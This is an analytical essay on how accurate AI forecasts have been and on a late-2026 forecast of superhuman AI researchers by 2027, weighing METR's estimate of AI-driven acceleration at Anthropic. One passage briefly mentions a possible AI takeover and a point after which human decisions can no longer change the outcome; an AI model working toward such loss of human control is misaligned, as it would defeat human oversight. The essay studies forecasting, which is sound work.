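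Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single date, and they compared the 62 predictions by experts with the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs. About a third of the experts (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39 percent of the non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already proved wrong showed the same pattern. They found little support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

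Armstrong and Sotala blame a lack of feedback for the poor record of forecasts of when advanced AI will be built. Nobody had built it yet, so nobody had learned from a wrong guess. They concluded that experts add nothing to these forecasts.

That doesn't make the dates wrong. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 20 years away meant 2030, which is still possible. If people say "20 years" in every decade, those who say it 20 years before the event will be right by accident. The finding is a reason to ignore the experts' authority on the date, not to expect AI later.

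*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the AI Impacts surveys reflect the same habit. The 2023 survey fits, since its median of 2047 was 24 years ahead. But researchers put the date 45 years ahead in the 2016 survey and 38 years ahead in the 2022 survey, so the habit can't explain all three results.

### The scores from the 2022 tournament

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction, also forecast nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the outcomes concerned AI capabilities. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International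 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

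Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These outcomes probably had a common cause, since companies improved language models faster than either group expected. So as evidence that the experts understood AI better, the four ratios together are not much stronger than one of them alone. If the outcomes had been independent, the ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence.

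Across all 38 questions the experts had no advantage. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. One reason is that specialists in both AI and climate expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' better forecasts of AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field, rather than from knowing more about AI.

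Knowledge or practice did help, because a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance from the middle of the field to about the third percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

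### What a median can fix

Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile. But the medians were no more accurate than extrapolating the existing trend, and there was only weak evidence that they were more accurate than assuming no change.

Medians help because individual mistakes partly cancel out. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Weitz, 2026) describes the same effect in forecasts of American economic growth. Corporate finance chiefs disagreed with one another three times as much as professional forecasters did, yet their consensus was as accurate as the professionals'.

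Averaging forecasts doesn't remove errors that the forecasters share. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 70 percent, and 100 people forecast it who come from a group whose forecasts average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A typical individual error is √(20² + 15²), or 25 points. Averaging the 100 forecasts shrinks the scatter to 15/√100, or 1.5 points, but the typical error is still √(20² + 1.5²), or about 20 points. Adding a million more forecasters from the same group would still leave an error of about 20 points. So when an official sees the median forecast of hundreds of experts, one eccentric expert will have little effect on it, but the experts may all have underestimated AI.

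### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media, and the respondents were unusually convinced that AI would be powerful and dangerous. Half expected that machines could do every task better than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

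| Question | Starting level in the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
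| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, except on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Some had not extrapolated its trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. They overestimated scores on SWE-Bench.

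The revenue forecasts were further off. This was partly because the survey gave respondents a starting figure that was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone, yet they expected about half the actual revenue and over three times the actual level of public worry. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse outside the benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

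### The expert panel and FrontierMath

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more distinguished members, but its forecasts of the same mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, were much worse. The benchmark consists of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to score 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23 percent of the experts had a central forecast of 90 percent or more. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026, which is higher than the central forecasts that more than three-quarters of the experts gave for 2030.

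The panel also underestimated progress in coding. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

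A reader's comment under that article gives a reason for caution about such comparisons. The section had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best single model's score therefore rose from 7 percent to 33 percent, while the number of problems that at least one AI system could solve rose from three to five. The panel still underestimated the pace of progress, but a jump on so short a test is weak evidence about AI in general.

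Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was among its more bullish members on FrontierMath, but he still expected a top score of only 32 percent by the end of 2026. The best score had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025. He gives two reasons why his forecast was too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a rate between the older trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. He had also thought of progress as adding percentage points, when a rise from 2 to 4 percent is better compared with a rise from 10 to 20 than with one from 10 to 12. The second mistake is easy to make with any new benchmark, because scores start low and a doubling adds only a few points.

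### Mathematics, 28 years early

The largest miss on record concerns mathematical discovery. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that an AI system seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is another Millennium problem, dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.

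A median of 2054 leaves some chance that the event happens earlier, and the size of that chance determines how surprised the forecaster should be if it does. Someone who thinks the chance is the same every year, and that the cumulative chance reaches 50 percent after 30 years, gives the event about a 4.5 percent chance of happening in the first two. Todd, who followed the field closely, had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Because this event came with a series of other surprises in the same direction, a forecaster should suspect that the forecast was wrong before attributing the result to luck, even though events with a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen.

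The expert panel did better because its question was looser and its deadline later. Its members were asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, and their median forecast was 60 percent. The Brier penalty for that forecast is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The penalty is less than 0.04 for the quarter of experts who said more than 81 percent, and more than 0.49 for the quarter who said less than 30 percent. A guess of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

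Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why AI is hard to forecast. They distinguished grind, which is progress from steady work and money, from insight. People can forecast grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem. Still, Armstrong and Sotala suggested that the age of the hypothesis was a hint that a proof wasn't close. This was a mistake, because it treated "hard to predict" as if it meant "late." Todd made a similar mistake when he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. AI systems went from the first to the second in months.

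### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

Other forecasts overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven high-profile public predictions, of which five had been resolved by September. Only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The site marks the other four as missed: Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 percent of code that year.

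One success in five seems to conflict with Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Part of the difference comes from the choice of predictions, since a site that collects the most attention-grabbing ones will collect the most extreme. The scoring also differs. Todd found that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in 6 to 18. If it takes nine months, it is a miss in the ledger but a three-month delay in Todd's scoring. Todd's method is more useful to an official deciding whether to prepare, who can allow more time than the leaders predict. Superforecasters needed the opposite correction. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

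Todd's comparison covers 18 months of fast progress, so the forecasters who expected the most progress were bound to look accurate. He is also judging his own forecasts, though he reports his misses, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. But people who think AI will transform the economy in the 2030s and people who think it never will both expected no large effects in 2026, so this result does little to show which of them is right (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). AI use at work grew slightly faster than expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent.

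### Technology and politics

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters deserve their reputation when they predict technology, but not when they predict politics. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and AI agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he now says that his forecast of a great surge of AI propaganda was basically a miss, and that he was probably wrong to expect AI systems to shift people's political views. He also expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks, which hasn't happened. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, has a similar record so far.

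The explanation is plausible because forecasters can predict computing power by extending a trend, but they have no similar trend for predicting how Congress will react to an accident. Nardo adds that politics will matter more from now on, so forecasters' best skill is becoming less useful at the same time as people have started to rely on it.

But two works that share an author are a small sample, and the tournament's results suggest a different distinction between what people forecast well and what they forecast badly. People forecast hydrogen and carbon capture badly, even though both are technologies. Progress in them depends on subsidies and demand, much as public concern about AI depends on what else is in the news. People also got revenue wrong, although it is easy to measure and had a clear trend. Forecasters seem to do best where someone measures a quantity often, its trend is steady,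 and few people have to cooperate for the trend to continue. Benchmarks met those conditions for the forecasters of 2025, but the questions that matter most to the official, such as whether a government will act on a warning, do not.

### From short-run accuracy to long-run trust

One purpose of the tournament was to test whether people who forecast well over a few years hold particular views about the long run. If the best forecasters had all thought extinction unlikely, the official would have had a reason to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

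So the scores don't favor either side. They don't support the argument that the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk is right because superforecasters are good at forecasting, or the argument that worried people are right because AI moved fast.

Skill may still make a difference to long-run forecasts. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, which makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and the estimated risk of extinction is 0.3. If luck affects people's scores so much that the scores correlate only 0.4 with skill, the expected correlation between scores and estimated risk is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce anything between −0.15 and 0.15, so the institute would probably have found nothing significant even though the relationship was real.

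The scores also combine several skills, so a participant could rank high by being right about hydrogen and nuclear weapons while being wrong about AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to others. Even a perfect measure of skill on three-year questions would not show whether forecasts for 2100 use the same skill. Kahneman and Klein's financial analysts were equally confident in two kinds of judgment, although they had feedback on only one of them.

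### Which questions get answers

The 38 resolved questions are also not representative of everything a person might ask about the future. They had near deadlines and clear criteria, and they covered only what somebody had thought to ask in 2022. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16 percent named the event that went on to move markets. A forecaster can score well on every question in a list that omits the most important event, and catastrophes are likely to be among the omissions.

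A subtler bias affects questions that ask by what year something will happen, because they can resolve early only if it happens early. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 AI milestones an even chance of happening by 2040 and expect ten of them by the end of 2026. If exactly ten happen, the forecasters have been right so far, but anyone who looks only at the resolved questions will see ten milestones that all arrived about 14 years before their median dates. The forecasts that predicted too early a date are among the other 90, which nobody can score yet.

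The Millennium question and the panel's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 both entered the record this way, because AI reached the milestones early. But this doesn't explain all the underestimates. In the survey for 2025, all the questions had the same deadline, and people still underestimated revenue and progress on Cybench. The errors in that survey were smaller, though, and some were overestimates. That mix is probably a better guide to how far off AI forecasts are than a list of the most striking surprises.

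Good results over a large collection of questions can hide errors in one area. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The study found that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. If a platform gives each of 1,000 events a 20 percent chance and 200 happen, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. But those 200 could include 30 of the 100 events about AI and 170 of the other 900, in which case the platform underestimated how often AI events happen by a third.

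### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

Superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 percent. People who worry about AI often say that the superforecasters' errors in forecasting AI benchmark results discredit this low estimate. Whether they do depends on how the superforecasters arrived at it. In the simplest model, the estimate is the chance that vastly more capable AI arrives by 2100, multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction.

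| Reasoning behind the 0.4% | Chance that such AI arrives | Chance of extinction if it does | New estimate if arrival is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will come, but people will cope" | 80% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| "It probably won't come this century" | 10% | 4% | 4% |

The benchmark results are mainly evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. They should hardly change the risk estimate of a forecaster who expects people to cope with it, but one whose estimate is low because they doubt it will arrive soon might have to raise that estimate up to tenfold. There are forecasters of both kinds. For the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, much of the dispute was about timing, so the recent surprises should move them more than they should move someone who expects people to cope.

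Faster AI progress could also raise the chance in the other column, because safety researchers and governments would have less time, or it could help the defenders. The model treats the two chances as separate, and nobody has measured how one affects the other.

Forecasters have underestimated a dangerous ability as well as harmless ones. The survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the help its models could give with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high." The median forecast was 30 percent, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many respondents had expected models to struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but they hadn't expected models to be of much use to people with only basic training.

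Forecasters have so far underestimated AI's abilities and, in the few cases anyone has scored, sometimes overestimated its harms. Kokotajlo, who was right about much of the technology, expected AI propaganda to do more damage than it did. A capability can exist for years before anyone does much harm with it, because someone has to want to use it that way and others have to fail to stop them. It would be unwise to infer that forecasts of extinction are also too high, since nobody would be left to score one that came true.

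The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If Bostrom does affirm it, an official who now trusts the two groups equally on the timing of AI should trust the experts nine times as much as the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the official's trust should barely change, because the ratio is only 99 to 91 in the superforecasters' favor.

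## One forecast examined: superhuman AI researchers in 2027

On November 10, 2026, six forecasters at the AI Futures Project made a prominent prediction that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Unless someone slows AI development first, it will be clear long before 2030 whether they were right. They showed most of their steps, and nearly all of them depend on one measurement at one company.

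### What the authors predicted

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A company past this point could still keep its researchers, because people and AI together might do better than either alone. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

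Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
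| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In August, Lifland gave the easier milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving by January 2030, but by November expected even the harder one in 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast changed less because it already gave SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Kokotajlo's dates had been getting earlier all year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the spring.

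### From benchmark scores to a date

The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic tracks its models with an index of benchmark scores, and METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

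METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about that figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). Simple addition gives 1.8 (1 + 0.8), so the choice of method hardly matters.

Lifland and colleagues then compare the 1.7 with their best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculate that, on this one measure, reality is five months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* was already a fast scenario. Its co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication, and he suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for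 speed.

To get a date for SAR, the authors use several methods.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
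| Keep only the simulations in the authors' main model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

These five opinions are not independent, because the straight-line method is a simplified version of the main model and much of the data comes from Anthropic or its employees.

One such extrapolation, the August version of the staff-report method, takes the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder. The result therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Kokotajlo thought the present speed-up could be as low as 1.04, in which case the growth would take almost nine doublings and lead to the spring of 2030.

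The February date in the table needs the most caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the main model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The authors treat METR's result as a sign that the model was wrong, which is reasonable, but a surprising measurement may also be mistaken. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80 percent of the time if the true factor is at least 1.7, and 10 percent of the time if it is lower. Someone who fully trusted the August model would then raise the 4 percent to 25 percent. Keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 raises it to 100 percent. When the authors also require a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates move later, because the acceleration then looks less steep.

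### How far the date moves

The first uncertainty about consequences is how fast Anthropic is progressing. The straight-line method's later date, September 2027, was ten months away at publication. At twice the historical rate, ten months would bring progress that used to take 20. The middle column below keeps the amount of progress needed fixed and changes only the speed.

But a different rate would also change how much progress Anthropic made over the past year. At a rate of 2, it made 24 months' worth, and at 1.3 only 15.6, which would leave another 8.4 months' worth to do. The last column includes this correction.

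| True rate | SAR, with the distance fixed | SAR, with last year's progress corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | February 2028 | September 2028 |
| 1.4 | January 2028 | June 2028 |
| 2 | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| 3 | May 2027 | January 2027 |

So "in 2027" depends on METR's central estimate being about right, while "by the end of 2028" holds across METR's whole range. This rough calculation assumes that the forecast's estimate of the distance is right and that the pace stays constant.

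The row for 1.4 shows METR's estimate when it includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

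The shape of the curve is also in dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at the Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matches the data quite well. The difference matters because a jump, unlike a steeper slope, gives no reason to expect faster progress to continue next year.

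### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The straight-line method doesn't depend on the cause of the acceleration, but any forecast of further acceleration does. If AI causes most of the acceleration, better AI should speed up research further, which could in turn improve AI faster. If AI accounts for 50 to 80 percent of the acceleration and the overall rate is between 1.3 and 3, the factor due to AI is between 1.1 and 2.4.

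METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. A field can speed up without automating its research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

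Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods. If the growth in compute hasn't sped up, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor productivity must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold increase in productivity.

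Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) tests the staff figures with a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, progress would be 7^0.55, or 2.9, times as fast, and Anthropic would be willing to give up 91 percent of its experiment compute to keep its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies that AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI, but the gap between 1.3 and 7 is too large to ignore.

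Other evidence also shows that people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) has compared how long programmers take on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, they took 19 percent longer with AI. In a later study, some of the same programmers were about 18 percent faster with it, although the data were also consistent with no gain. METR thinks the true gain may be much higher, because people who rely heavily on AI tended to stay out of the study. It also warns that the programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

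Lifland and colleagues had partly answered this objection in August. They argue that if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the reported speed-ups are too high but their trend is still informative. Reported coding speed-ups at Anthropic rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, and exaggeration could explain most of that rise only if it had grown. It may have, since enthusiasm for AI has grown too.

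The strongest point in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not the compute that researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more of this compute. Tadepalli calculates that including it cuts AI's share to less than half, which puts the factor due to AI below √2, or about 1.4. AI could still be the underlying cause if it prompted Anthropic to expand the experiments. But a company can't copy chips the way it copies software, so this part of the acceleration is less likely to lead to further acceleration.

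### After the milestone

Reaching SAR is different from reaching TED-AI. Suppose one author gives SAR a 70 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50 percent chance by the end of that year. That author must think that if SAR arrives, there is about a 71 percent chance that TED-AI follows before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, explains that the second step might be quick because a company with SAR can use it to build better AI.

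Tadepalli replies that people who expect TED-AI much later usually dispute this step. They think progress outside AI research will have to wait for data collected in the real world. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't bear on this step. A reader could therefore accept the 70 percent for SAR, put the chance of the second step at 20 percent, and end up with 14 percent for TED-AI.

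Mowshowitz also distinguishes the arrival of such a system from the date of visible effects in the physical world, the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the date of an AI takeover. The date of visible effects may depend on hospitals and courts as much as on AI companies, and the evidence from Anthropic does not show how quickly hospitals and courts move.

### If nobody slows down

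The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although its authors want a pause. Their "likely" therefore applies only if governments and companies reject their advice. An official who sees a one-in-four chance of a slowdown, and puts SAR in 2027 at 15 percent with a slowdown and 60 percent without one, should put the overall probability at about 49 percent.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. This probably reflects some disagreement with the AI Futures Project, since the same essay says that a slowdown would lengthen the timelines. But comparing the two figures requires first checking whether both leave out the chance of a slowdown.

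A modest slowdown would make the forecast hard to score. For example, the two-month delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period would move a September arrival to November and a December arrival to February 2028. If the arrival slipped into 2028, people could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met. The August dates are also not quite comparable with the November ones, because they assumed a stricter condition, development "as fast as is technically feasible".

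"Slowdown or no slowdown" also leaves out other options. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, a government could slow the acceleration by limiting the computing power that companies use for research, without limiting what they use to serve customers. That option looks much less effective if AI labor accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration.

### From Anthropic to the reader

The forecast reaches the official through three parties, Anthropic, METR and the AI Futures Project.

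Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the speed-up from AI. It is preparing to sell shares, but it would also find it awkward to cross its own policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the old rate with AI as the plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in a private version of the same report Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In this case, the company's public wording understated the speed-up, which makes the result harder to dismiss as advertising.

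Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra points out that the reasons for the 80 percent are missing too, so readers have to take that figure on trust, though they can examine the 1.9 at least roughly.

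METR's assessments of Anthropic deserve some trust. It took no payment from the company beyond free use of its models. One member of its team turned down a job offer from Anthropic and had a colleague without that conflict review the work. METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. But in May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey in it was weak evidence. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. Because METR often disagrees with Anthropic,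 its agreement is more informative.

Some of METR's caution did not reach the public. The 80 percent was a guess that METR called substantially uncertain, but the forecasters converted it to a factor of 1.7 for their model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and omits that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

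Several well-known people then reached similar conclusions, but their agreement adds little because they started from the same report. Cotra works at METR, though not on this project, and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's draft. A similar measurement at a second company would be stronger evidence than all of these reactions. Tadepalli sees a hint of contrary evidence at Google DeepMind, whose new models have caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's on public benchmarks. If automated research gave those two companies such an advantage, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that it may still be behind on unreleased models.

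### The authors' record

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of recent years and says that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted. That figure comes from its authors' own August update, not an outside assessment. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace at 65 percent in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and revised it to about 75 percent in July.

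At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70 to 90 percent, it would start between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and early 2029. That is still very soon, but later than "five months ahead" suggests.

The two results differ because they measure different things. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmarks and data-center construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. A co-author replied that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of practical usefulness, had since passed the scenario's figure. Todd's numbers support the reply. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

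But the criticism was about the speed-up, which by the authors' estimates has gone from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it in less than a year. Either AI's contribution to research rose sharply in 2026, or at least one of the measurements is badly wrong. The SAR forecast depends more on the speed-up than on revenue or benchmarks, so the authors' good record on those is only partly relevant.

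### What more data could settle

A bare 50 percent for TED-AI before 2028 would not show that one company's speed can move the date of SAR by a year, that the next step has almost no data behind it, or that the forecast applies only if nobody slows down. These uncertainties also differ in how soon anyone could reduce them. Anthropic already knows how much its experiment compute has grown, and publishing that number would settle much of the argument with Tadepalli. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company, which could let officials see the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors.

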